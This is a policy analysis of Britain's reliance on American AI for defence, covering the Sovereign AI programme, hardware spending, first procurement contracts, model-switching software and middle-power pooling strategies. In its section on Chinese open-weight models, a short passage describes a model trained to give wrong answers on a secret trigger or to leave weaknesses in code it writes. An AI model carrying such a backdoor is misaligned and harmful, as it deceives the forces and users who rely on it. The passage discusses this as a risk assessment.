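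British ministers have more room to refuse than the threats alone suggest. Polling in August 2025 found that two-thirds of Britons wanted Britain to enforce its digital tax laws even if this strained relations with Trump, investingLive (2026) reported. Starmer's government had considered changing the tax during trade talks but kept it after Canada gave way, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025). Burnham has resisted pressure on trade too. In September Greer complained that Britain's alignment with EU rules made it harder to expand the American trade deal, according to Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026). ABC News' *UK, EU agree deals on trade and youth movement, reshaping post-Brexit relationship* (2026) reported in November that Britain had agreed closer trade ties with the EU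 anyway.

Britain's digital services tax may be a bargaining chip. *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (Moroses, 2026) argues that countries with such taxes could gain leverage over American negotiators who want to remove them. At a rate of 2 per cent, £808 million of tax implies about £40 billion of taxable revenue in Britain, so the companies that pay it have a valuable market to protect. If ministers gave up the tax, they could ask for written guarantees of access to American AI in return. They would need to secure those guarantees before repealing it, since Canada gave up its tax to restart trade talks and Trump then broke them off again.

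## What Britain's own AI programme can replace

The government's main attempt to build a fallback for American AI is Sovereign AI, a programme that gives British companies investment, computing time and public contracts. By December 2026 it had started paying for two useful parts of a fallback: software that should let the armed forces switch between AI models, and a service that runs open-weight models on British computers. It had not produced a British replacement for the best American models or the chips that run them.

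### Where the programme came from and what it can do

The idea dates from January 2025, when the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote a plan for ministers that recommended a new unit to back British AI companies. The UK government's one-year progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* put the unit's funding at up to £500 million. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, argued for the programme in a speech in April 2026, the month it opened. According to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*, she said five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier.

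Sovereign AI works partly like a venture capital fund, which buys shares in young companies in the hope that a few become large. It also has powers that private investors lack. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* lists time on public supercomputers, funding for datasets and automated laboratories, refunds of visa costs for foreign recruits, and government contracts.

Its first shareholding was in Callosum, a London company that helps AI models run across different kinds of chip. Six other start-ups received time on public supercomputers, and the UK government obtained a right of first refusal on future investments in some of them. One of the six, Cosine, makes AI that writes software for customers in defence and critical infrastructure.

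These stakes may help the companies grow, but they do not guarantee that the companies will stay British. A minority shareholder usually cannot stop a sale to an American buyer, so ministers would probably have to use the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block takeovers on security grounds.

The programme's budget has grown since April. Woollacott (2026), in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, reported a pledge of a further £60 million in October, made at about the same time as the wider package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The ceiling of the programme's procurement scheme, which awards contracts, rose from £100 million in August to £180 million by December. Grants for datasets and laboratories could reach £160 million over four years, subject to approval, according to the UK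 government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*.

The government has not clearly explained how these sums fit together. If the contracts and grants both come out of the £560 million, about £220 million is left for buying shares and everything else. For comparison, the British chip company Fractile raised £165 million in a single funding round in May 2026.

### The £1.1 billion plan

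Kendall announced the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) on 8 June, four days before the American order against Anthropic and more than three months before the defence partnership, so it was a response to neither. In September, SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* described it as a £1.1 billion plan for greater control over AI.

The government does not appear to have published an overall split between new and existing money. The plan and its press release, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, give enough detail for a rough estimate.

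| Item | Amount | New or existing money |
|---|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million | Described as new, but ministers had already announced £100 million for novel chips |
| Venture fund for chip companies, led by the American investor Playground Global | Up to £150 million | New fund, with money from the state-owned British Business Bank |
| Development and testing of AI hardware | £120 million | Apparently new |
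| Skills | £80 million | £45 million new, £35 million existing |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million | Described as new |

The items total £1,118 million. Ministers had previously announced at least £135 million of this, so at most £983 million, or 88 per cent, is new. The new amount could be much lower, because the £750 million for the supercomputer may come from the £2 billion the government had committed by January to expanding Britain's computing capacity.

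Most of the plan will do little for Britain's independence in the 2020s. Joint defence systems could enter service years before the supercomputer, which researchers, start-ups and public services will share. None of the five items directly funds a British frontier model. The plan does not include the £500 million for Sovereign AI or another £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will mainly run scientific simulations.

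### The first two contracts

On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the procurement scheme's first two winners. Arondite won £3.1 million and Doubleword £2 million. The total of £5.1 million is about 2.8 per cent of the £180 million available.

More awards should follow. The scheme opened on 31 August with four competitions, on NHS productivity, efficient computing, AI for defence and the security of AI agents, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The contracts pay for demonstrators, working versions that companies test in real conditions before wider use. Spending only a few million pounds at this stage is sensible because some demonstrators will fail.

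The harder step is getting a successful demonstrator into general use. People in the industry told Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, that bureaucracy and unclear funding slow down the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's current agreement with Palantir is worth about 78 times as much as Arondite's contract. Until the ministry buys British products on a scale closer to that of the Palantir agreement, the scheme will have shown that alternatives can exist but will not have replaced much American technology.

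Arondite's main product, Cobalt, connects drones, sensors and other equipment from different manufacturers. UKTN's *AI defence startup from ex-Army officer raises £9m* (2025) gave minefield clearance as an early use, with several autonomous machines working together to find and disarm mines. The Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use Cobalt.

The new contract, part of Taskforce RAID's work, pays for a project called Sovereign Harness. A harness is the software that gives an AI model data and passes its answers to other programs. According to the Cabinet Office, Arondite's version will let the armed forces switch between models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems.

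The defence competition also asked for AI that works on vehicles and with soldiers on foot, where connections are often poor. Sovereign AI admitted that the armed forces have "critical gaps" in this kind of AI. Improving it would also reduce dependence, because a model that runs on a vehicle does not need a foreign company to answer each request.

Arondite keeps the intellectual property it creates. If every military model connects through Cobalt, the ministry could become unable to replace Cobalt. Relying on Arondite would be less dangerous than relying on an American company, because Washington would have less power over the supplier, but Arondite could still raise its prices. The ministry could reduce this risk by publishing the technical rules for connecting to Cobalt, so that another company could build a substitute.

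Doubleword, founded in 2021 by researchers from University College London and Oxford, will provide its open-weight service for 18 months and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Lower costs matter for a fallback because British computers might suddenly have to take over work from an American service. If a department sends two million requests a day and the British machines can handle one million, halving the computing power each request needs would let them handle all two million.

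Doubleword's earlier results suggest this target is realistic. The Cabinet Office said the company had tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, which would cut the cost of each answer by about two-thirds. NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* put Doubleword's costs 90 to 95 per cent below those of other leading providers. The two figures are probably based on different comparisons. NVIDIA, an American chip company, also has an interest in the result because Doubleword uses its technology.

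### How the armed forces could change models

When engineers build a program around one company's model, they often write that company's formats and quirks into many parts of it. A layer between the program and the model keeps them in one place. In the imaginary system for protecting undersea cables, such a layer could work like this:

1. It collects each ship's position, speed and recent course in a standard format.
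2. A small program called an adapter turns this information into a request that the current model can process.
3. The model returns an answer, for example that a ship is probably dragging its anchor.
4. The adapter converts the answer into a standard warning, with the ship's name, the reason and a score.
5. The officers' screen shows the ten ships with the highest scores.

If the model's supplier withdraws, engineers write an adapter for another model and leave the rest of the system alone.

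Writing the adapter may take only days, but finding a suitable model to put behind it can be much harder. Replacing one American online service with another would not help if a US order covered both. A model that runs in Britain would avoid this problem, but only if the forces had enough computers to run it. On a small patrol boat, they might need a model that fits on a single chip.

The forces would also have to test the new model on past ship movements, including harmless behaviour that looks like sabotage, and adjust its scores. Security staff would have to approve it for classified data. Engineers would have to rewrite its instructions, since wording that suits one model may work badly with another.

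A worse model could still be a good fallback. With the original model, the four officers check the top ten ships in under eight minutes. If they had to check the top 20 with the substitute to catch as many real threats, they would need 15 minutes, still far less than the hours it would take them without a model.

The benefit depends on preparing before a cut-off. If testing takes three weeks and security approval another six, a ministry that starts afterwards leaves its officers without a model for nine weeks. With a second model approved in advance, they might be able to switch within an hour, but the ministry would have to repeat the tests whenever it updated either model or changed the sensors. Sovereign Harness could make this much cheaper, but someone would still have to pay for the second model, its computers and the tests.

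### What is British at each layer

Changing the model solves only part of the problem, because an AI system also needs chips, computers, connecting software, data and skilled people.

| Layer | What Britain has | What it gets from abroad | What the government's plans change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Arm's designs and several start-ups | Most advanced AI chips, from American designers and mainly Taiwanese factories | Up to £400 million to buy specialised chips |
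| Cloud and computers | Public supercomputers and some private data centres | Large American cloud services | More public computing power and Doubleword's service |
| Models | Specialised models and new laboratories | American frontier models; American and Chinese open-weight models | Open-weight models on British computers, and training time for start-ups |
| Integration software | Arondite's Cobalt | Palantir's platform | Sovereign Harness |
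| Data | Military sensors and public records | American intelligence and satellite images | Grants for datasets, with no known military ones |
| Staff | Strong universities and AI companies | Recruits from abroad | Bursaries, doctoral places and visa refunds |

**Chips** will be the hardest foreign technology for Britain to replace. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs technology that other companies build into their chips, but Britain has no factory that makes the most advanced AI chips. The UK government said in the hardware plan that it would not try to copy every part of the global supply chain. It hopes instead to give British designers a first large customer. Of the £400 million for specialised chips, £150 million is for novel chips that run trained models. British companies may not win the orders, and any that did would probably still have their chips made abroad.

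Chips already in Britain keep working if deliveries stop, so computers on British soil have value even with American parts. Isambard-AI uses more than 5,000 NVIDIA chips, but its operators are British. Engineers in Bristol started in late 2023 without a data centre or an operations team and had the machine running in less than two years, using open software that they control, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. In the private sector, BT and the British company Nscale are building data centres at three BT sites, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*.

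These projects have barely changed the government's everyday computing, much of which runs on American cloud services. UKTN's opinion article *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) estimated that large American technology companies hold £8 billion in British government contracts. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's ai@cam programme, described a contradiction in British policy, with the state funding AI research and computing at home while public bodies bought AI from abroad. The procurement scheme directly addresses this criticism, but only on a small scale so far.

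**Models** are where the programme could help soonest and where it falls furthest short of the best American technology. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Cosine received 500,000 hours of chip time on Isambard-AI, less than four days' use of the whole machine, to train a coding model that the company says will be built, owned and deployed entirely in Britain. The American company Meta used about 31 million hours of chip time to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. Cosine's allocation is enough to train a specialised model or to train an existing one further, but not to build a rival to frontier models.

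The government's science advisers do not expect Britain to manage without those models. The Council for Science and Technology sent ministers its advice in July, and the government published it on 19 October. The council recommended investment in skills and data as well as trusted access to leading models, according to *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026). It warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" without urgent action (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting similarly told SC Media UK that businesses can gain a lot of control by using open-weight models and systems that can switch suppliers, but that they remain strategically dependent if foreign companies control the most capable models.

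How much it matters if a British fallback lags behind American models depends on the task. A specialised model may be good enough to rank ships near an undersea cable. But a fallback that was a year behind could leave a power station exposed, because an attacker with a better model may find unknown weaknesses in its software before the defenders do.

Integration software is the most promising layer for Britain to replace, because Arondite has a working product and military users. The data, especially American satellite images, may be harder to replace, and the programme's datasets are for start-ups rather than military operations.

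The staff shortage is easiest to measure in the semiconductor industry, which the government expects to be short of 10,400 workers by 2030, almost two-thirds of its current workforce of 16,350. The government's plan provides 1,200 undergraduate bursaries over three academic years and support for 500 more doctoral students. Even if all of them joined the industry, they would fill about a sixth of the gap. The plan also includes work on apprenticeships and other routes, but these will take time. Arondite tripled its staff in 2026 and still had only 80 people.

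### The problem of Chinese open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models. If British forces want the most capable model that no American company can switch off, the obvious candidates are these Chinese models, but Britain treats China as a security threat.

A Chinese model running on a British computer with no outside connection could not send data to China. But its developer could have trained it to give wrong answers only in response to a particular signal, such as a certain ship's name. Testers who did not know the signal might never find the fault. A model that writes software could also leave weaknesses in the code.

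The Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published a rule on whether British forces may use Chinese open-weight models. Ordinary procurement rules may not settle the question, because ministers can exclude a supplier on national security grounds, but a British company can download a free model without a contract with its developer. The government has restricted Chinese technology before. In 2022 it told departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the companies that made them were subject to Chinese security laws.

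The American partnership probably rules out Chinese models for joint systems. In December 2025 Congress ordered the US defence department to keep models from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems. The Americans would be unlikely to connect their systems to such a model even if it passed Britain's own tests.

This leaves American and European open-weight models, which are generally weaker. Doubleword has already used Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's software for running it. The government does not appear to have named the models for the new contract. Britain could keep using its own copy of Nemotron after a sudden cut-off, but it might not get a newer version, since NVIDIA could stop releasing its models openly or Washington could try to block their release.

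For most defence work, a somewhat weaker model from an ally looks like the better fallback. The ministry could still test Chinese models on isolated computers to measure the gap, without using them in operations.

### UKAI's warning of a "vassal state"

On 28 October UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, called for a sovereign AI action plan in the following week's Budget. It considered the government's approach too fragmented and warned that Britain risked becoming a "vassal state". Koopman (2026), in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, had reported what was probably the same appeal two days earlier.

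Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, an Israeli cybersecurity company, supported the call for a plan. She told Woollacott that "piecemeal funding announcements are tactical at best" and that the defence budget should include a strategy for AI tools to support critical national infrastructure. The criticism is fair, because the government has published separate sums for chips, start-ups, grants and contracts, but no plan showing which American systems Britain most needs to be able to replace, or by when.

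UKAI also has a commercial interest in the answer, because its members would win many of the contracts. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, argued earlier in the year that British firms needed "real routes to revenue", according to City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI*. He still wanted Britain to keep working with global technology companies, and defined sovereignty in terms of control and resilience in Compare the Cloud's *UK AI Plans Fall Short Without Backing Home Firms, Warns UKAI*.

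Contracts with British companies would not always provide that control. A British company might sell the Ministry of Defence a product that sends every request to an American model, and that product would still fail in an American cut-off. Ministers could guard against this by asking each bidder to show what would still work if its foreign suppliers withdrew. The procurement scheme sets a weaker condition, requiring only that companies be registered in Britain and build their AI there.

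Calling Britain a "vassal state" is also an exaggeration, since a vassal has to obey and Britain is not known to have changed any policy for fear of losing American AI. UKAI's warning is more convincing as a prediction of what could happen if public bodies keep buying American systems without a way to switch away from them.

The government does not appear to have replied to UKAI directly. Its closest response came on 2 December, five weeks after UKAI's appeal, when Narayan announced the two contracts and said ministers were "putting our money where our mouth is". The announcement was a reasonable answer to the demand for public contracts, but it did not include the single plan that both UKAI and the Council for Science and Technology had requested.

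## Whether Britain should accept, spread or share its dependence

Britain's own AI programme may give the armed forces a fallback for some tasks, but it is not about to produce a rival to the best American models, so Britain still has to decide how to manage its reliance on them. Roa Powell, Nayana Prakash and Carsten Jung of the think tank IPPR address this in *Locked in*, published on 11 November 2026, seven weeks after Burnham announced the defence partnership. They argue that governments are spending billions on sovereignty while it is still unclear how much control Britain could achieve.

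They describe two camps. One thinks Britain cannot compete and should accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can get. The other wants Britain to rely on other countries as well as the United States, and to build technology that others will rely on. IPPR shares the second camp's wish for more control but doubts that Britain can get it alone. It recommends working with other middle powers, which have substantial technical and economic weight but are smaller than the United States or China.

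Under any of these approaches, Britain would probably keep using American frontier models for years. The approaches differ on how to make that safer, and therefore on what Britain should ask for in the defence partnership.

### Accepting dependence on good terms

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that building everything at home is too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. It defines sovereignty as the ability to act strategically, with real choices, and does not treat reliance on partners as a threat in itself.

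Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, are more hopeful. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), they argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The military equivalent would be a navy that uses an American model better than the Americans do. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns countries against assuming that someone will always be willing to sell them AI, but also against concluding that they must build their own because sellers might refuse.

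A February 2026 Chatham House research paper called deliberate alignment with either the United States or China the most coherent route for many middle powers, because it avoids spreading limited resources across several partners. For Britain, a NATO member, that could only mean the United States.

These writers do not want Britain to take whatever Washington offers. Leicht's main proposal is "compute for access", which he explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI. It would work roughly like this:

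1. A country offers an American AI company a site, electricity and quick approval for a large data centre, ideally one that uses a gigawatt of power and opens within one to two years.
2. The company gets computing power to run its models for customers, which it badly needs.
3. In return, it promises in writing to sell its models in that country whenever it sells them in the United States.
4. If Washington later plans to restrict exports, the company has a contract to honour and a reason to lobby for an exemption.

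The economist Cristina Caffarra argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this makes the problem worse, because European governments would be giving permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to the companies they already depend on. She has a point about control, since an American company's data centre in Britain would still be subject to American orders, and American authorities can request data that such companies hold abroad. Civo, a British cloud company that competes with them, raised the issue of data requests in a passage quoted by the House of Lords Library.

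Leicht's bargain also covers only ordinary commercial access, which is less than the defence partnership would need. He told 80,000 Hours that governments would find it much harder to negotiate equal access for their own use, because that affects national security. They would have to meet shared security standards, which Washington would probably set and which would inevitably cover ties to China. A new data centre in Britain might therefore help a British bank keep access to its AI model without giving the Royal Navy a right to use one.

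Advocates of negotiation disagree about whom to negotiate with. Leicht prefers the companies, because the US government can reopen a deal over something unrelated, as it did when it brought food standards into talks on the Tech Prosperity Deal. In August, researchers at the University of Surrey instead recommended seeking guarantees between governments and entering the risk of losing access in national risk registers and procurement terms. For a military system, the Surrey advice seems better, because a company cannot promise to disobey an export order and only the US government can promise not to issue one. Britain would still want a separate promise from the supplier.

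Recent attempts to secure access without much to offer in return have not gone well. In early June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The American order cut off foreign access less than two weeks later, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026). G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that month, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Starmer asked Trump to put Britain on a list of countries with approved access but was rebuffed, according to *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, an opinion article on ConservativeHome (Holly, 2026).

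Someone who accepts dependence should therefore welcome the defence partnership but press for good terms. Britain could ask for the same model versions as American forces, notice before any withdrawal, and a copy of the models to run on its own computers. It has most reason to ask now, before its forces rely on anything the partnership produces. If the United States refused all three, ministers would at least know how much risk they were taking.

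### Building something other countries need

The second camp hopes to make dependence mutual, preferably through a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that other countries cannot easily avoid. The usual example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are the only ones that can print the most advanced chips. The United States could not cut itself off from ASML without harming its own chip industry.

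Winter-Levy argues that chokepoints would be valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if AI progress is fast and the best models stay far ahead of cheap or open alternatives. Washington would then have both the means and the motive to ration access. If open models stayed close behind, Britain could manage without such leverage by running a nearly equivalent model itself.

IPPR's authors think that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint on its own, even with ambitious reform. A look at the obvious candidates supports them:

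- **Chip designs.** Arm's technology is in most of the world's phones and a growing number of data centres, but the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm, and a free alternative, RISC-V, exists.
- **Data centres.** Britain has to compete with places where power is cheaper and quicker to obtain. Carnegie researchers estimated that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19 per cent less in Britain than in America, mainly because a grid connection takes ten months longer.
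- **Testing AI for dangers.** The AI Security Institute is among the best in the world, but it needs American models to test, and the June order cut it off too.

The data-centre estimate and the point about the institute come from *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an August article for the Centre for British Progress by Callum Coleman and Ed Lawrence, a former Treasury adviser. They are more optimistic than IPPR and want the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce to win guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament.

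One of Coleman and Lawrence's ideas is for Britain to specialise in verification technology. If the United States and China ever agreed to slow AI development, each would need to check that the other was not secretly training new models. They compare the equipment to a speed camera and suggest that the government buy it from British companies such as Amodo in Sheffield. Britain would then have something that both superpowers needed. But its leverage would depend on an agreement that does not exist, and the superpowers might prefer to build their own equipment.

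Their other main proposal is less speculative. They want enough computing capacity under British legal and operational control to keep critical public, scientific and national security work running if foreign models become unavailable. The government would have six months to publish a target. That capacity would be useful even if Britain gained no leverage.

The Chatham House paper from February had sensible advice for this camp: audit the supply chain, pick one or two strengths and concentrate investment there. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* similarly treats setting priorities as the main difficulty for middle powers. Trying to become indispensable at everything would cost nearly as much as self-sufficiency.

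In the defence partnership, this approach would mean building parts that American forces also use. Taskforce RAID has already sped up work on AI for underwater detection. If American ships came to rely on a British detection model, Washington would immediately lose something by cutting Britain off. But the June export order came from the Commerce Department, which does not operate ships, and the prospect of that loss would deter such an order only if the officials issuing it knew about it.

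### What middle powers could pool

IPPR proposes that Britain manage its dependence on American frontier models by joining other middle powers that have substantial capability to contribute. No single member would be indispensable in every respect, but IPPR thinks the group could be. In September, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concluded that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve some choice.

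Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, found that other middle powers increasingly recognise the need to cooperate, and urged Britain to help them. Coleman and Lawrence think Britain is well placed to bring together the democracies that control chokepoints, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, perhaps through its 2027 G20 presidency.

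What they would pool matters a great deal, because some versions cost almost nothing and one costs hundreds of billions.

The cheapest thing for countries to share is bargaining power. Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea could negotiate access to American models together, using British testing expertise, Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips as leverage. A blogger proposed such a coalition as an alternative to building a model (guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*), but admitted that it might break down. Its weakness is that each member must be willing to harm its own interests to help another. If Washington cut off only Britain, the Dutch government would have to consider restricting ASML's sales in support, and Washington could offer the Dutch something to stay out of the dispute.

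A second option is to share the cost of open-weight models. In July Chatham House suggested that Britain's Sovereign AI programme back British, European and Commonwealth open-source developers to create capability that no single ally could fund. Leicht is sceptical, arguing that a group that trained its own model but stayed four months behind the leaders would spend almost as much as they do and have little to sell, while one that copied the leaders would still need access to their models. He also expects American opposition, since an open model would give terrorists and hostile states the same capabilities and undercut American companies.

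His criticism is strongest if the aim is to share in the economic gains of being first, but a defence ministry looking for a fallback needs less than that. The strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese, and British forces have good reasons not to use them. A model from Britain's allies that nobody could switch off would give them a usable alternative, even if it was a year behind the best models and never made a profit.

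The most ambitious option is a joint frontier model. Leicht's educated guess is that it would cost $500 billion over four years, shared by a group that might include European countries, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. If members paid in proportion to the size of their economies, Britain's share would be about an eighth, or very roughly £45 billion. That equals 15 per cent of planned spending on the armed forces over four years, and about 80 times the £560 million pledged to Sovereign AI, including October's increase.

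Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree. The project would have no obvious customers, and the United States might press its members to stop. But Leicht, who usually argues for importing AI, concedes that if the frontier matters as much as some people fear, and if Washington is as unreliable as they fear, a joint model is the only way to be certain of access. Every cheaper strategy depends on one of those fears being wrong.

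### What Ukraine and Canada supply

Since August, Britain has signed agreements with two middle powers that show what pooling looks like in practice. Neither agreement would give Britain a replacement for an American frontier model.

Ukraine offers the more valuable military asset. Britain can train models on its battlefield data in the Avengers AI Labs, and the two leaders agreed in their *Joint Declaration of Intent* to cooperate in three ways:

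- The governments would develop models together, set up secure routes for sharing data and computing power, and jointly check that systems are safe and reliable.
- Companies would develop and test AI for military problems that the governments had agreed on.
- Universities would work on autonomy, cyber security and synthetic data, meaning artificial examples for training AI.

Data from a real war can make a specialised model much better. To recognise a camouflaged vehicle through smoke, a drone needs thousands of examples, which no British exercise could supply. Britain could keep a finished model even if Ukraine later stopped sharing data. But front-line data would do little to help a model recognise suspicious ships in the North Sea, the kind of threat the American partnership seems to concern.

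Battlefield data also does not produce a general-purpose model that can write software or analyse a long intelligence report. Ukraine chose an American model, Google's open-weight Gemma, for its national language model, according to the Ukrainian foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report on open-source AI. The foreword describes sovereignty as owning the layer that adapts the model. Ukraine can keep the copy it has, but it depends on Google for any new version of Gemma.

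The declaration is not legally binding. The leaders agreed to start with pilot projects and promised further arrangements within a few months. They also agreed to respect each country's control over its own data and to share results with other allies only by mutual agreement. Britain would need Ukraine's consent to pass a model trained on Ukrainian data to the American partnership.

The agreement with Canada is about understanding AI rather than supplying it. Kanishka Narayan's department announced it on 13 October as a renewal of a 2024 partnership. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on common security standards, compare ways of testing frontier models, and share information about the models' risks and capabilities. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations between the AI Security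 Institute and its Canadian counterpart.

That could avoid duplicated work, and each institute might notice something the other had missed. It would help much less if the United States cut Britain off, because both institutes test mainly American models. Some of the most sensitive information will also travel through the Five Eyes, which includes the United States. The announcement contains no promise of models, computing power or military systems.

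A broader agreement with Canada is conceivable. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argued in February that Britain and Canada both lack scale and should work together to put AI into practical use. Canada has Cohere, a company that trains its own language models. But a deal to run Cohere's models on British military computers would differ from the agreement the governments announced.

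### Cost, time and exposure

The approaches look more alike over the next two years than in the 2030s. The entries below are rough judgements based on the assumption that Britain keeps buying American AI while it builds or negotiates an alternative.

| Approach | Cost to Britain | Time needed | Military capability lost meanwhile | Exposure if Washington withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept dependence and negotiate terms | Low at first, plus whatever Britain concedes | Months for a contract, about two years for a large data centre | Very little | High, unless Britain holds its own copies |
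| Build technology others need | Probably billions, with no guarantee of success | Many years | Little, unless the money comes from other defence projects | High until Britain also has a fallback |
| Pool bargaining power | Mostly diplomatic effort and favours to partners | One to several years | Very little | A cut-off is less likely but does as much damage |
| Share open-weight models | A share of several billion pounds or more | Perhaps two or three years | Some, if forces switch to a weaker model early | Moderate, because forces keep a working model |
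| Build a joint frontier model | Around £45 billion | At least four years | Little, unless Washington retaliates | Low once it works, but high until then |

Leverage makes a cut-off less likely, while a fallback limits the harm if one happens anyway. A country with only leverage would be in serious trouble if that leverage failed, so the part of Coleman and Lawrence's plan about British-controlled computers seems more urgent than the part about becoming indispensable.

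Britain would lose much more militarily if it stopped using American AI before it had a substitute, but none of these proposals requires that. The British government also does not want to choose between partners. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said in April that work with other middle powers should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with Washington, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

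There are also some problems that no group of middle powers can solve alone. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of powerful AI, but accepts that this requires both the United States and China.

### Several dependences instead of one

One objection to pooling is that Britain would replace one unreliable partner with several. Canada could elect a government with other priorities, an American company could buy a French one, and any member could stop paying.

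The risk depends heavily on how the partners divide the work. If five countries each supply an essential part of a system, and each has a 3 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is about 14 per cent. If Britain put the yearly chance of an American withdrawal at 10 per cent, pooling would make a failure more likely than relying on the United States alone.

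Now suppose each of the five holds a full copy of the model and the data, so any three can keep the system going. The system then fails only if three or more leave in the same year, which would happen about once in 4,000 years with the same invented figures.

The second figure is far too optimistic, because the partners would not decide independently whether to leave. They would probably all use American-designed chips, and the US government could press them all at once. A coalition of five countries that run their models on the same American cloud service has a single point of failure, regardless of what its members have agreed. Shared standards, duplicate copies and computers in several countries would protect Britain more than additional partners would.

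The American partnership could make such a coalition easier or harder to build. American export rules might stop Britain from sharing a joint model with other allies, so ministers who wanted to keep that option would have to ask for the partnership's terms to allow it before negotiations end.
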